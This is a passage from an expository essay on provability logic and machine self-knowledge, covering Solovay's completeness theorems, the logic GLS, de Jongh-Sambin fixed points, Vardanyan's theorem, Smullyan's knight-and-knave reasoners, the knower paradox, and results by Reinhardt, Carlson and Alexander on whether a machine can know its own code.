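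*For every world i except 0, PA proves that Sᵢ implies □("h comes to rest at some world that i sees").* Suppose Sᵢ is true, so that h reaches i and stays there. h can reach i only if there is a proof of ¬Sᵢ, the sentence saying that h does not come to rest at i. "h reaches i" is a Σ1 sentence, so if it is true, PA proves it. PA therefore proves that h reaches i and does not stop there, and so that h comes to rest at some world that i sees.

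In fact, h never leaves world 0. If it did, it would come to rest at some other world i, and it would have moved there because PA proved ¬Sᵢ. PA would then have proved a false sentence, which is impossible because PA is sound.

PA can't prove this last fact. Since S₀ is true and world 0 sees every other world, PA does not prove ¬Sⱼ for any j from 1 to n. So for each world in the tree, it is consistent with PA that h comes to rest there.

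We now read each letter p as "h comes to rest at a world where p is true". Provability in PA then behaves like □ in the tree. For every formula B and every world i from 1 to n, if B is true at i, PA proves that Sᵢ implies the reading of B, and if B is false at i, PA proves that Sᵢ implies the negation of that reading. We can check this by working up from shorter formulas to longer ones, using the two italicised facts about Sᵢ in the step for □.

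A is false at world 1, so PA proves that S₁ implies the negation of A's reading. If PA proved A's reading, it would also prove ¬S₁, which we have just shown it doesn't. So there is a reading of A that PA does not prove, as the theorem requires.

The smallest example is □p → p, whose countermodel has a single world, world 1, where p is false. Solovay's construction adds world 0. The function h comes to rest at world 1 exactly when PA proves that it doesn't, so S₁ is equivalent to □¬S₁. Since p is true at no world, it is read as a sentence that PA refutes, and □p → p becomes □⊥ → ⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Solovay's argument that PA does not prove this statement is therefore a roundabout proof of Gödel's second theorem.

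*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* contains computer-checked proofs of versions of both of Solovay's theorems, written in the programming language Lean. Its two programmers finished the proof of the first theorem in April 2025 without any AI-generated code. In *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search*, Becker and Sierra Miranda (2026) replace the tree of worlds in Solovay's proof with a failed search for a proof. They treat the search as a game between a verifier and a refuter. The verifier has a winning strategy exactly when the formula has a proof. Otherwise the refuter has a winning strategy, which is a finite tree that a function like h can climb.

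For GL, this is a new proof of an old result. It is more useful for ER, a logic with one box for each of two theories, where the second theory proves every self-trust statement about the first. No class of ordinary possible-worlds frames matches ER, so earlier proofs had to work around its models. Becker and Sierra Miranda's argument for ER is about as simple as their argument for GL.

### What is true of the machine but beyond its proofs

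GL is the logic of what PA proves about its own provability. Solovay's second theorem concerns what is *true* about it. Since PA is sound, □P → P is true for every P, even where PA does not prove it. The logic GLS takes all the theorems of GL as its starting point, adds □A → A for every formula A, and keeps modus ponens as its only rule of inference. Solovay showed that

GLS proves A if and only if every reading of A is true.

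GLS has to drop necessitation, because the rule would make it inconsistent. □⊥ → ⊥ is one of the new axioms, so necessitation would give □(□⊥ → ⊥). Löb's formula would then give □⊥, and the axiom □⊥ → ⊥ would give ⊥. The rule is safe in GL because PA also proves everything GL proves. In GLS it would take us from "this is true" to "PA proves this", which fails for PA's consistency, since that is true but PA can't prove it.

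The formulas that GLS proves and GL does not are the truths about its own provability that PA misses, so far as this language can express them. Marchal, who writes G* for GLS, lists several, including these:

| Formula | Meaning for PA |
|---|---|
| ¬□⊥ | PA is consistent |
| ¬□□⊥ | PA does not prove that it is inconsistent |
| ¬□¬□⊥ | PA does not prove that it is consistent |
| ¬□¬□□⊥ | PA does not prove that it fails to prove its inconsistency |

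The self-trust axiom for ⊥ is ¬□⊥. From □□⊥ → □⊥ and ¬□⊥ we get ¬□□⊥. For the third row, Löb's formula gives □¬□⊥ → □⊥, and since □⊥ is false, □¬□⊥ is false too. The last row follows in the same way from the theorem □¬□q → □r, taking q as □⊥ and r as ⊥. None of the four is a theorem of GL, because every formula that begins with □ is true in the one-world model.

Together, the second and third rows mean that □⊥ is undecided in PA. PA can prove that if it is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥. But as the two-world model showed, even assuming its own consistency, PA can't prove that it does not prove □⊥.

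GLS is decidable too, because it proves A exactly when GL proves A from the self-trust statements □B → B for the formulas □B that occur in A. For ¬□¬□⊥, those statements are □¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥ and □⊥ → ⊥, and GL derives the formula from them. A program can therefore decide which formulas of this small language are true under every reading, although no program can list all the truths of arithmetic.

Solovay's second theorem depends on the same reduction. If GL does not derive A from those self-trust statements, some tree has a root where they are all true and A is false. Because they are true there, world 0 can behave like a copy of the root for every part of A. The sentence S₀ then implies that A's reading is false, and since S₀ is true, that reading is false.

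Both theorems need adjusting for machines that prove falsehoods. PA + □⊥ is again an example. If □ now means provability in that theory, the theory proves □⊥ and therefore □A for every A, even though it does not prove every A. The logic of what it proves about its own provability is GL with □⊥ as an extra axiom. This follows from a general result that Albert Visser proved and the Lean project has checked.

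The same machine is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, or ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥. Lev Beklemishev completed a classification showing that GL plus this formula, with modus ponens but without necessitation, gives every formula that is true of the machine under all readings. The classification also covers theories that prove something false but no false Σ1 sentence. For these, the true principles include ¬□⊥ and □(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B), but □A → A does not hold for every A. GLS is the correct account only if the machine is sound.

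### Removing self-reference

Self-referential sentences are behind most of these results, but GL shows that we can often do without them. In 1975 de Jongh and the Italian logician Giovanni Sambin independently proved the fixed-point theorem. Suppose every occurrence of p in a formula A(p) lies inside a box. Then there is a formula D that does not contain p, and no letters that weren't already in A(p), such that GL proves

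D ↔ A(D).

D is also unique, in that GL proves any two such formulas equivalent. The diagonal lemma already guaranteed a sentence with the required property, but it constructed that sentence using code numbers. The new theorem gives an equivalent sentence without self-reference, and algorithms exist for finding it.

When p occurs inside only one box, we first replace that box and its contents with ⊤, any fixed truth, and simplify. We then substitute the result for p in the original formula. The table shows this calculation for four sentences.

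| Equivalence | With ⊤ for the boxed part | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬⊤, which is ⊥ | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □p | ⊤ | □⊤, which is ⊤ |
| p ↔ □¬p | ⊤ | □¬⊤, which is □⊥ |
| p ↔ (□p → q) | ⊤ → q, which is q | □q → q |

The top row is Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent to PA's consistency, ¬□⊥. □⊥ implies □G, so G, which implies ¬□G, also implies ¬□⊥. In the other direction, □G implies □□G by internal necessitation, and it implies □¬□G because PA proves G → ¬□G. So □G implies □⊥. Hence ¬□⊥ implies ¬□G, which is equivalent to G. All of PA's Gödel sentences are therefore provably equivalent, however we construct them, so we can speak of "the" Gödel sentence.

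Henkin's sentence is in the second row. Its fixed point is ⊤, which PA proves, and this is Löb's answer to Henkin's question.

A sentence N in the third row is equivalent to its own refutability, meaning that PA proves N ↔ □¬N. N is also equivalent to □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent. N is therefore false, and PA can't refute it. This is also the sentence S₁ from the smallest case of Solovay's proof, where h moves to world 1 only if PA is inconsistent.

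The last row is the sentence L from Löb's proof, which again comes out as a self-trust statement, here for q.

The fixed-point theorem requires p to lie inside a box because otherwise a fixed point may not exist or may not be unique. No sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬p, the liar paradox, and every sentence satisfies p ↔ p. The theorem also does not apply to Rosser's undecided sentence, from his 1936 improvement of Gödel's theorem. Rosser's sentence depends on whether a proof of a sentence comes before any proof of its negation, and a box in GL can express only that a proof exists.

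### One logic for many machines

Solovay's first theorem relies on few properties of PA. De Jongh and colleagues pointed out in 1991 that, given a natural provability predicate, it holds for any theory that proves induction for formulas with bounded quantifiers, proves that 2ˣ exists for every x, and proves no false Σ1 sentence. For some weaker theories, it is still unknown whether GL is the right logic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the answer may depend on unsolved problems in computational complexity.

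The theorem also holds for much stronger theories. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) states it for the set theory ZF, where the letters can stand for any sentences about sets. ZF proves PH and the consistency of PA, while PA proves neither. Yet the formulas that ZF proves about provability in ZF, under every reading, are exactly those that PA proves about provability in PA. A machine can therefore learn much more mathematics without gaining any new general principle about its own proofs that can be expressed in this language. This also means we can't tell from GL how much mathematics a machine knows.

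The standard provability predicate has the logic GL, but some unusual formulas that also pick out a theory's theorems obey other logics, as Kreisel's reply to Henkin would lead us to expect. *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (2025) constructs such formulas for two decidable logics called ND and ND4. Its proof uses one function to pick a world in a finite countermodel, much as Solovay's h does, and another to build the provability predicate to match. Other predicates, modelled on ones that Solomon Feferman introduced in 1960, have the logic K, which is GL without Löb's formula. Separately, *Infinitary provability logic* (2026) proves a partial analogue of Solovay's theorem for an infinitary version of GL.

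### Adding quantifiers

GL's letters stand for whole sentences, so it can't express a statement about all numbers. If we add predicates and quantifiers, we can ask, for example, whether

∀x □A(x) → □∀x A(x)

holds for every A. If PA proves A of each number, does it prove the generalisation? The answer is no. Let A(x) mean "x does not code a proof of ⊥". Since PA is consistent, this is true of each number, and PA can verify it case by case. The generalisation is PA's consistency, which PA does not prove. Robinson arithmetic had the same trouble with "no number is its own successor", but there we could fix it by adding induction. The converse, □∀x A(x) → ∀x □A(x), is a theorem of PA for every A.

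GL axiomatizes the propositional principles of provability, but the principles that involve quantifiers cannot be axiomatized. In 1984 Franco Montagna showed that the obvious candidate, GL combined with ordinary predicate logic, does not prove everything it should and lacks the fixed-point property. Two years later Valery Vardanyan proved the general result, which Vann McGee found independently.

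A quantified formula is on the list if *for every* reading *there is* a proof of that reading in PA. Logicians call a condition of this form, "for every x there is a y such that a mechanical check succeeds", a Π⁰₂ condition. The condition for propositional formulas has the same form, but Solovay's theorem reduces it to a finite search through trees. Vardanyan showed that no such simplification is possible with quantifiers, because the set of formulas on the list is Π⁰₂-complete, which means that it is as hard to decide as any set with a definition of this form. No program can list the set's members, so it has no axiomatisation.

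*An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem* (Borges and Joosten, 2021) reports that Vardanyan obtained the same complexity even when the language is restricted to a single one-place predicate and no box inside another box. The quantified counterpart of GLS is even more complex. Sergei Artemov proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of quantified formulas that are true under every reading.

The axioms of quantified GL miss some principles but still form a good system. *Recursive inseparability of classical theories of a binary predicate and non-classical logics* (2025) studies this system with only one-place predicates. Its theorems are still undecidable, and possible-worlds models do not match them exactly. *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) shows that we can embed finite models of quantified modal logic in arithmetic, much as Solovay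 did for propositional logic, if we can choose a non-standard provability predicate for each model. Vardanyan's theorem still stands because it concerns the standard predicate.

Borges and Joosten found a fragment for which a program can decide which principles PA proves under every reading. Its formulas combine predicates using only "and", the universal quantifier and ◇, where ◇A means ¬□¬A (PA does not refute A). The fragment has no negation or "if … then", so it can't state Löb's formula as a single formula.

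## What is the difference between believing, knowing and knowing that one knows?

GL and GLS are about what a machine believes. Beliefs can be false. For example, a machine that believes exactly the theorems of PA + □⊥ wrongly believes that it is inconsistent. Nobody can know a falsehood, so knowledge requires more than belief, and the simplest proposal is that the belief must also be true. Smullyan's logic puzzles show how much difference this requirement makes.

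### Smullyan's reasoners

In *Forever Undecided*, where □p means that a reasoner believes p, Smullyan ranks his reasoners by what they believe about their own beliefs:

- A *type 1* reasoner believes every tautology, and if he believes p and p → q, he believes q.
- A *type 2* reasoner is a type 1 reasoner who also believes (□p ∧ □(p → q)) → □q for all p and q.
- A *type 3* reasoner is a type 2 reasoner who is *normal*, meaning that whenever he believes p, he believes □p.
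- A *type 4* reasoner is a type 3 reasoner who believes that he is normal. He believes □p → □□p for every p.
- A *type G* reasoner is a type 4 reasoner who believes Löb's formula, □(□p → p) → □p, for every p.

A type 4 reasoner meets the three conditions on provability, and PA is of type G. Smullyan sees no point in adding a type for reasoners who know that they are of type 4, because every type 4 reasoner already knows this. A type 4 reasoner believes each statement in the definition of his type, and since he is normal, he also believes that he believes it.

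A *conceited* reasoner believes □p → p for every p, so he thinks he can't make a mistake. A *modest* reasoner believes □p → p only when he believes p. Marchal credits the word "modest" to Rohit Parikh. Every type G reasoner is modest. If he believes □p → p, then by normality he also believes □(□p → p). He then derives □p by Löb's formula, and p from □p and □p → p.

### The native's remark

The reasoners visit an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. Let k be the sentence "this native is a knight". If the native says p, then k ↔ p is true, and a visitor who believes the rules of the island believes it too. A native can therefore supply the kind of fixed point that the diagonal lemma provides in PA.

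Suppose a native tells a type 1 visitor, "You will never know that I am a knight", where knowing something means believing it correctly. The visitor reasons that if the native is a knave, the remark is false, so the visitor will correctly believe that the native is a knight. The native would then be a knight, so he can't be a knave. The visitor now believes that the native is a knight, and because he has reasoned correctly, he knows it. But then the remark was false and the native is a knave. This contradiction shows that no native can make the remark to such a visitor, although Smullyan points out that a native could truthfully make it to a dead person.

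Suppose the native instead says, "You will never *believe* that I am a knight." As before, the visitor can reason that if the native is a knave, the visitor will believe that he is a knight. But this belief might be false, so it no longer follows that the native is a knight. To finish the argument, the visitor would need the self-trust statement □k → k.

Suppose the visitor is accurate, meaning he never believes anything false, but does not believe this about himself. We can finish the argument and conclude that the native is a knight. The visitor never believes this, because if he did, the native's remark would be false and so would his belief. He also never believes that the native is a knave, since that is false. He therefore never decides, just as PA neither proves nor refutes its Gödel sentence, which satisfies the same equivalence, k ↔ ¬□k.

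A conceited visitor finishes the argument and comes to believe k. From k ↔ ¬□k he infers ¬□k, so he believes that the native is a knight and that he himself does not believe it. Smullyan calls such a reasoner *peculiar*. Smullyan doubts that a real person could be peculiar, but a type 1 reasoner can be peculiar without contradicting himself. A normal reasoner can't, because he would believe both □k and ¬□k.

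A type 4 visitor becomes inconsistent just by assuming that he is consistent, as in Gödel's second theorem. He reasons: "Suppose I come to believe that this native is a knight. Then I will believe what he said, that I don't believe he is a knight. Since I am normal, I will also believe that I do believe it, so I will be inconsistent. But I am consistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight. That is what he said, so he is a knight." The visitor now believes k and, by normality, □k. He also believes ¬□k, so he is inconsistent.

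The visitor could have avoided this by doubting the rules of the island. PA has no such option, because its fixed points are theorems.

Marchal uses the same island to illustrate Löb's theorem. A type 4 student is worried about his exams, and his teacher tells him that if he believes he will pass, he will. The student trusts his teacher, so he believes □s → s, where s is "I will pass", but he doesn't believe s. A native then tells him, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, you will pass." This gives him k ↔ (□k → s), where k is "the native is a knight". The formula has the form of the sentence L in Löb's proof, so the student can follow the steps of that proof. He comes to believe that he will pass, and he does pass if the teacher was right.

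### Knowledge as true belief

The first version of the native's remark used the definition of knowledge as true belief:

Kp = p ∧ □p.

Marchal takes it from Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*, in which Theaetetus proposes it to Socrates. With this definition, PA proves the usual principles of knowledge:

- *Kp → p.* This is immediate, because p is one half of Kp.
- *Kp → KKp.* KKp is Kp ∧ □(p ∧ □p). If Kp is true, then so is □p, and internal necessitation gives □□p. By distribution, these combine into □(p ∧ □p).
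- *K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq).* Modus ponens gives q, and distribution gives □q.

Also, whenever PA proves p, it proves □p and therefore Kp. Together these principles make up S4, a standard modal logic of knowledge. Since KKp → Kp is an instance of Kp → p, PA proves that KKp and Kp are equivalent, so on this definition knowing that one knows is the same as knowing.

S4 is not quite the full logic of K. We need to add a formula named after the Polish logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk:

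K(K(p → Kp) → p) → p.

Marchal calls Grzegorczyk's formula "rather ugly", but its effect is easier to follow in possible-worlds models. In models of S4, two different worlds can see each other, and the formula rules this out. The finite models of the resulting logic, S4Grz, are the finite models of GL, except that each world also sees itself. This fits the definition of K, since Kp should be true at a world when p is true there and at every other world it sees.

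According to Marchal, George Boolos, Robert Goldblatt, and Kuznetsov and Muravitski independently discovered that S4Grz is the logic of K. This means that S4Grz proves a formula exactly when PA proves every reading of it, with K read as "true and provable". *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* gives Lean proofs of this theorem and of a second one, that S4Grz proves a formula exactly when every reading of it is *true*. For □ we needed two logics, GL for what PA can prove and GLS for what is true. For K, S4Grz describes both, so PA can prove every general truth about its own knowledge that this language can express.

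### A difference the machine cannot see past

Since PA is sound, every sentence it believes is true, so it knows exactly the sentences it believes. GLS proves this equivalence, □p ↔ Kp, because □p → p is one of its axioms.

PA can't prove □P ↔ KP for every sentence P. The equivalence amounts to □P → P, which, by Löb's theorem, PA proves only if it proves P. So PA must already believe P to prove that its belief in P would be knowledge.

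Although □ and K pick out the same sentences, they obey different laws. In this table, X stands for □ or K:

| Principle | □ in GL | □ in GLS | K in S4Grz |
|---|---|---|---|
| XA → A | No | Yes | Yes |
| If A is a theorem, so is XA | Yes | No | Yes |
| X(XA → A) → XA | Yes | Yes | No |

No consistent logic has reflection, necessitation and Löb's formula together, by the argument that rules out necessitation in GLS. Löb's formula is the one that fails for K. Kp → p is a tautology, so PA proves it, and K(Kp → p) is therefore true for every p. If Löb's formula held for K, PA would know everything, including ⊥.

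### What the machine can know about its ignorance

Philosophers call Kp → KKp *positive introspection*, and □p → □□p is the same principle for belief. A Löbian machine has both. *Negative introspection* for belief is ¬□p → □¬□p, which means that whenever the machine does not believe p, it believes that it doesn't. If we add this to GL, we can derive □⊥:

1. □¬□p → □⊥, a theorem of GL.
2. ¬□p → □¬□p, by negative introspection.
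3. ¬□p → □⊥, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬□⊥ → □⊥, from line 3 with ⊥ for p.
5. □⊥, from line 4.

Line 1 is an instance of □¬□q → □r, which expresses in modal logic that a consistent Löbian machine can't prove any sentence unprovable, not even 0 = S0.

A machine that proves every instance of negative introspection must also prove that it is inconsistent. PA + □⊥ is such a machine, but it doesn't prove that there is any sentence it can't prove. It proves □p for every p, so it proves of each sentence that it can prove it.

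A sound machine can prove conditional statements about its ignorance, such as Gödel's second theorem, ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥. Marchal imagines asking the machine whether it is consistent. It never answers, but it eventually prints this conditional, which explains why. It also proves ¬□□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, "if I do not prove that I am inconsistent, I do not prove that I am consistent either". This follows from the first conditional because □⊥ implies □□⊥, so ¬□□⊥ implies ¬□⊥.

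The machine can prove more about what it doesn't *know*. ¬K⊥ means ¬(⊥ ∧ □⊥), which is a tautology, so the machine knows that it does not know ⊥, even though it can't prove that it does not believe ⊥. PA also knows that it doesn't know the Gödel sentence G. Since PA proves G ↔ ¬□G, it proves that G and □G are not both true, which is ¬KG. But it can't prove ¬□G, because it can't rule out that it believes G falsely.

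But PA can't know that it is ignorant of *whether* G is true. No consistent Löbian machine can prove, for any sentence P, that it knows neither P nor ¬P. Suppose it proved both ¬KP and ¬K¬P. These are equivalent to □P → ¬P and □¬P → P. If the machine were inconsistent, it would believe both P and ¬P, and the conditionals would then give ¬P and P, a contradiction. The machine can carry out this argument itself, so it would prove its own consistency, which no consistent Löbian machine can do.

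So negative introspection fails for K too. If ¬Kp → K¬Kp were true for every p, a machine that did not know whether p was true would know that it did not know. We have just ruled that out, so the principle could hold only for a machine that knew the answer to every question it could express. PA is not such a machine, because it leaves G undecided.

### The knower paradox

So far, K has been built from □. We could instead add knowledge to arithmetic as a predicate, Know(x), that applies to the codes of sentences, and write down whatever principles seem right. David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960 that some very plausible principles lead to a contradiction. Informally, their paradox concerns the sentence "the knower knows that this sentence is false". The derivation below condenses the one given by de Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light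 of Haack's Criteria*:

1. D ↔ Know(⌜¬D⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
2. Know(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D, because nobody can know a falsehood. Call this sentence E.
3. D → ¬D, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬D, from line 3.
5. Know(⌜E⌝), because the knower knows that E is true.
6. Know(⌜¬D⌝), because ¬D follows from E, and the knower knows what follows from what he knows.
7. D, from lines 1 and 6, which contradicts line 4.

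De Vos and colleagues report that philosophers accept line 2 but otherwise agree little on how to solve the paradox. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) draws attention to line 5, which requires the knower to know that whatever it knows is true. If we deny line 5, we can still hold that whatever the knower knows is true.

Provability avoids the paradox in this way. If Know(x) means "x is provable in PA", then D is equivalent to its own refutability, and we saw that such a sentence is equivalent to □⊥. E is then equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA, so line 2 is true. Line 5 is false because it would require PA to prove its own consistency.

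The argument fails for the operator K at a different line. Line 2 becomes K¬D → ¬D, which is a tautology, so PA proves it and knows it. Line 5 therefore holds for K, and so does line 6. But no sentence D satisfies line 1 if PA is consistent. Suppose PA proved D ↔ K¬D, which is D ↔ (¬D ∧ □¬D). Then D would imply ¬D, so PA would prove ¬D and therefore □¬D. Together these give K¬D, so PA would also prove D and be inconsistent. The corresponding remark on Smullyan's island is "You will correctly believe that I am a knave", which no native can make to a type 1 visitor who believes the rules.

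### Why the diagonal lemma does not apply to K

The diagonal lemma applies to formulas with a variable that stands for the code of a sentence. The formula "x is provable" qualifies, but p ∧ □p does not, because it contains the sentence p itself as well as p's code. For any one sentence P, we can write KP in the language of arithmetic. To define K for all sentences at once in the obvious way, we would need the formula "x is true and x is provable".

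Alfred Tarski's theorem rules this out. It states that no formula True(x) of arithmetic makes

True(⌜P⌝) ↔ P

true for every sentence P. If there were one, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence T for which PA proves T ↔ ¬True(⌜T⌝). PA is sound, so this equivalence would be true, which contradicts True(⌜T⌝) ↔ T. Löb's theorem gave us a weaker result, that PA can't *prove* all the equivalences for any formula. By Tarski's theorem, they can't even all be true. Truth is definable for restricted classes, such as the Σ1 sentences, so for each of these classes PA can also define K.

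Tarski's theorem leaves open whether some other formula defines K without defining truth. In one sense, "x is provable" does, since PA knows exactly the sentences it proves. But PA can't prove that this or any other definition is right. Suppose that, for some formula C, PA could prove C(⌜P⌝) ↔ KP for every sentence P. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D for which PA proves D ↔ C(⌜¬D⌝). PA would then also prove D ↔ K¬D, which we have ruled out. Marchal concludes that a consistent machine cannot define its own knowledge. For a sound machine, this is correct only in the sense that the machine can't prove any definition right.

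Montague published a similar paradox for necessity in 1963, and *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes both results as generalisations of Tarski's theorem. The usual conclusion is that knowledge and necessity must be operators, which attach to sentences as "not" does, rather than predicates, which attach to names of sentences. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, argues that using operators is not enough to avoid the paradox. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* supports him, because it states the paradox for an operator and assumes the self-referential equivalence as an axiom. K avoids the paradox because PA does not prove any such equivalence for it. De Vos and colleagues also assess three logics that block the paradox in other ways.

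### Is true belief enough for knowledge?

Most philosophers would say that true belief isn't enough for knowledge, because someone who guesses correctly has a true belief but not knowledge. This objection has less force against a Löbian machine, which believes only what it can prove. *The Paradox of the Knower revisited* distinguishes a "thin" notion of knowledge, separate from evidence and justification, from a "thick" one that resembles mathematical provability, and argues that the knower paradox is more plausibly about the thick one. The machine's knowledge, K, is also thick, so it is closer to justified true belief than to true belief alone.

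Even justified true belief may not be knowledge. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier described people who have good reasons for a belief that happens to be true for unrelated reasons. In a mailing-list discussion, Marchal replied that he could not use Gettier's ideas because he has no notion of causality to start with. (His project begins with arithmetic and tries to derive physics from it.)

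But a machine can be in Gettier's situation without any causality. One example is PA + □⊥, which has the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. From this axiom, the machine proves the sentence "PA is inconsistent or PH is true", where PH is the Paris–Harrington statement. The sentence is true, but only because PH is true, which the proof doesn't use. PA can't prove the sentence on its own, so any proof must use the false axiom. By the definition of K, the machine knows the sentence, although few philosophers would call this knowledge. Such cases can't arise for a sound machine, whose axioms are all true. Marchal's argument is about sound machines, so soundness is a better answer to Gettier than the one he gave.

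Marchal also replies with the old argument that we can never be sure we are not dreaming. A dreamer may mistake a mere belief for knowledge, and Marchal claims that philosophers who reject true belief as a definition of knowledge are in effect pretending that they can tell waking from dreaming. The machine is indeed in the dreamer's position, because whenever it proves P it also proves KP, even if P is false. For example, PA + □⊥ proves that it is inconsistent and that it *knows* this, and both are false. But Gettier's objection doesn't require knowers to be able to tell when they have knowledge. A critic can add a further condition to the definition, such as that the proof uses no false axioms, and accept that the machine can't always check it. Marchal's own definition already requires the machine's beliefs to be true, which the machine can't always check either.

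## Can a machine know its own program?

PA can describe its own program. The sentence □P contains a coded description of PA's axioms and rules, and there is a program e for which PA proves, for every sentence P,

□P ↔ program e lists P.

PA can prove which program generates its beliefs. But if knowledge is true belief, PA can't prove that the same program generates its knowledge, because it can't prove that all its beliefs are knowledge.

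"Knowing one's own program" can mean different things. The least demanding is having a copy of it. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, we can rewrite any program so that it starts by writing out its own code. Such a program need not be able to prove anything, even about itself.

A knower is a machine if some program lists everything it knows. A machine may not know that it is one, and even if it does, it may not know which program lists its knowledge. In the same way, we can know that some ticket will win a lottery without knowing which one.

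### Knowing one's code and one's truthfulness

So far, K has depended on what PA can prove. To find out what any knowing machine could know, logicians add K to the language of arithmetic as an undefined symbol and give axioms for it, which produces a system called epistemic arithmetic. The machine knows the axioms of PA, with induction extended to formulas that contain K. K obeys the S4 principles from the previous section, and the machine knows those principles too. They include Kp → p for every p, so the machine knows that its knowledge is true.

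Such a machine can't also know its own code. Aldini, Fano and Graziani (2015), in *A note on knowing machines*, give a short proof. Let φ(x) be "program x never lists the number x". A machine that knew its own code could work out a program e that lists exactly the numbers x for which the machine knows φ(x), and it would know that e does this. Let D be φ(e), the sentence "program e never lists the number e". Then:

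1. K(KD ↔ ¬D), because program e lists e exactly when the machine knows φ(e).
2. K(KD → D), because the machine knows that its knowledge is true.
3. K(D ∧ ¬KD), from lines 1 and 2, since KD would imply both D and ¬D.
4. KD, from line 3.
5. K¬KD, from line 3.
6. ¬KD, from line 5, because whatever the machine knows is true. This contradicts line 4.

The equivalence in line 1 corresponds to the remark "You will never know that I am a knight", which no native of Smullyan's island can make. The knower paradox did not arise for K in the previous section because PA proves no equivalence of this kind for K, but a machine that knew its own code would have one.

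### What Reinhardt and Carlson proved

The contradiction depends on where K stands in relation to "there is a program". For a formula φ(x), let M(e) mean "for every x, the machine knows φ(x) exactly when program e lists x". We can then state three claims, each of which should hold for every φ:

| Claim | Formula | Consistent with epistemic arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|
| I am a machine | ∃e M(e) | Yes |
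| I know that I am a machine | K∃e M(e) | Yes |
| I know which machine I am | ∃e K M(e) | No |

The logician William Reinhardt established the top row in *The Consistency of a Variant of Church's Thesis with an Axiomatic Theory* (1985). He read "the machine knows p" as "p is true and provable" in a system that extends PA, a reading he credits to Löb. All the axioms of epistemic arithmetic hold under it. Since the system is sound, the machine knows exactly the statements that the system proves, and a program can list them.

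This reading doesn't work for the middle row, and PA is a counterexample. Let φ(x) again be "program x never lists the number x". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove φ(x) for every x, so it would know φ(x) exactly when φ(x) was true. But no program lists exactly the numbers for which φ(x) is true, because such a program would list its own number if and only if it didn't. PA can carry out this argument. If it could also prove that some program lists the numbers x for which it knows φ(x), it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. So if PA's knowledge is its true beliefs, PA is a machine but doesn't know that it is one.

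Reinhardt left the middle row as a conjecture. He had claimed a proof in an earlier version of his paper, but Andrej Scedrov found an error. Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000, in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*. He first split knowledge into levels, so that knowledge at each level could concern only knowledge at lower levels. He then showed that the levels could be collapsed into one without losing the axioms. The proof uses difficult results about the ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. Alexander (2013) proved a weaker version by elementary methods in *Fast-collapsing theories*.

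Carlson's theorem shows that a machine can know that everything it knows is true and that some program generates its knowledge, but the machine can't know which program.

### Alexander's machine

The other option is to give up the machine's knowledge that its knowledge is true. Samuel Alexander built a machine of this kind in *A machine that knows its own code* (2014). For each number n, he considers a set of axioms Σ(n), which consists mainly of the following:

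- the axioms of PA, with induction for formulas that contain K
- the S4 principles for K, except Kp → p
- for each formula φ(x), "I know φ(x) exactly when program n lists φ(x)"
- for each axiom A on this list, "I know A", "I know that I know A", and so on

For most choices of n, the axioms about program n are false, because an arbitrary program is unrelated to the consequences of Σ(n). But a mechanical procedure turns any n into a program f(n) that lists those consequences. By another form of Kleene's theorem, some program n lists exactly what f(n) lists. Program n then lists the consequences of axioms that mention program n itself. This is self-reference by substitution again, applied to programs instead of sentences.

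We now fix such an n and take "I know p" to mean "p follows from Σ(n)". Alexander checks that every axiom in Σ(n) is then true. The axioms about program n are true because of how we chose n, and "I know A" is true for each axiom A because every axiom follows from itself. Everything that follows from true axioms is also true, so the machine knows only truths. It also knows its own code, because it knows the axioms that identify program n.

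Kp → p is therefore true for every p, but the machine knows Kp → p only when it knows p. This follows from Löb's theorem, which applies because the machine's knowledge satisfies the three conditions on provability and the machine can use the diagonal lemma on K. It can use the lemma because it knows that K is equivalent to "program n lists".

PA is a machine of the same kind if we count everything it proves as knowledge, so that K is □. It then knows which program generates its knowledge, but not that this knowledge is true. If K is instead true belief, PA knows that its knowledge is true, but not which program generates it. PA knows the same sentences under both definitions, but whether it knows its own program depends on which definition we use.

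Aldini and colleagues suggest a small exception to the trade-off. Let e now be a program that Alexander's machine knows to list exactly the numbers x for which the machine knows "program x lists x", and let H be the sentence "program e lists the number e". The machine then knows KH ↔ H, which includes the self-trust statement KH → H. But this equivalence makes H a Henkin sentence, and by Löb's theorem the machine also knows H. It therefore gains no self-trust beyond what Löb's theorem already allows.

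A machine can know more about other machines. Alexander reports that there are machines M₀, M₁, M₂, … such that each knows the code of every machine in the series, including its own, and knows that the machines before it are truthful. The ordering can be more complicated, but if it contains an infinite descending chain, no such machines exist that also know some basic facts about computable ordinals. The same restriction matters for an AI agent that has to decide whether to trust its successor.

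### Lucas, Penrose and Benacerraf

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas thought Gödel's theorems showed that minds are not machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if he was right, no computer could have all the cognitive abilities of a human, even in principle.

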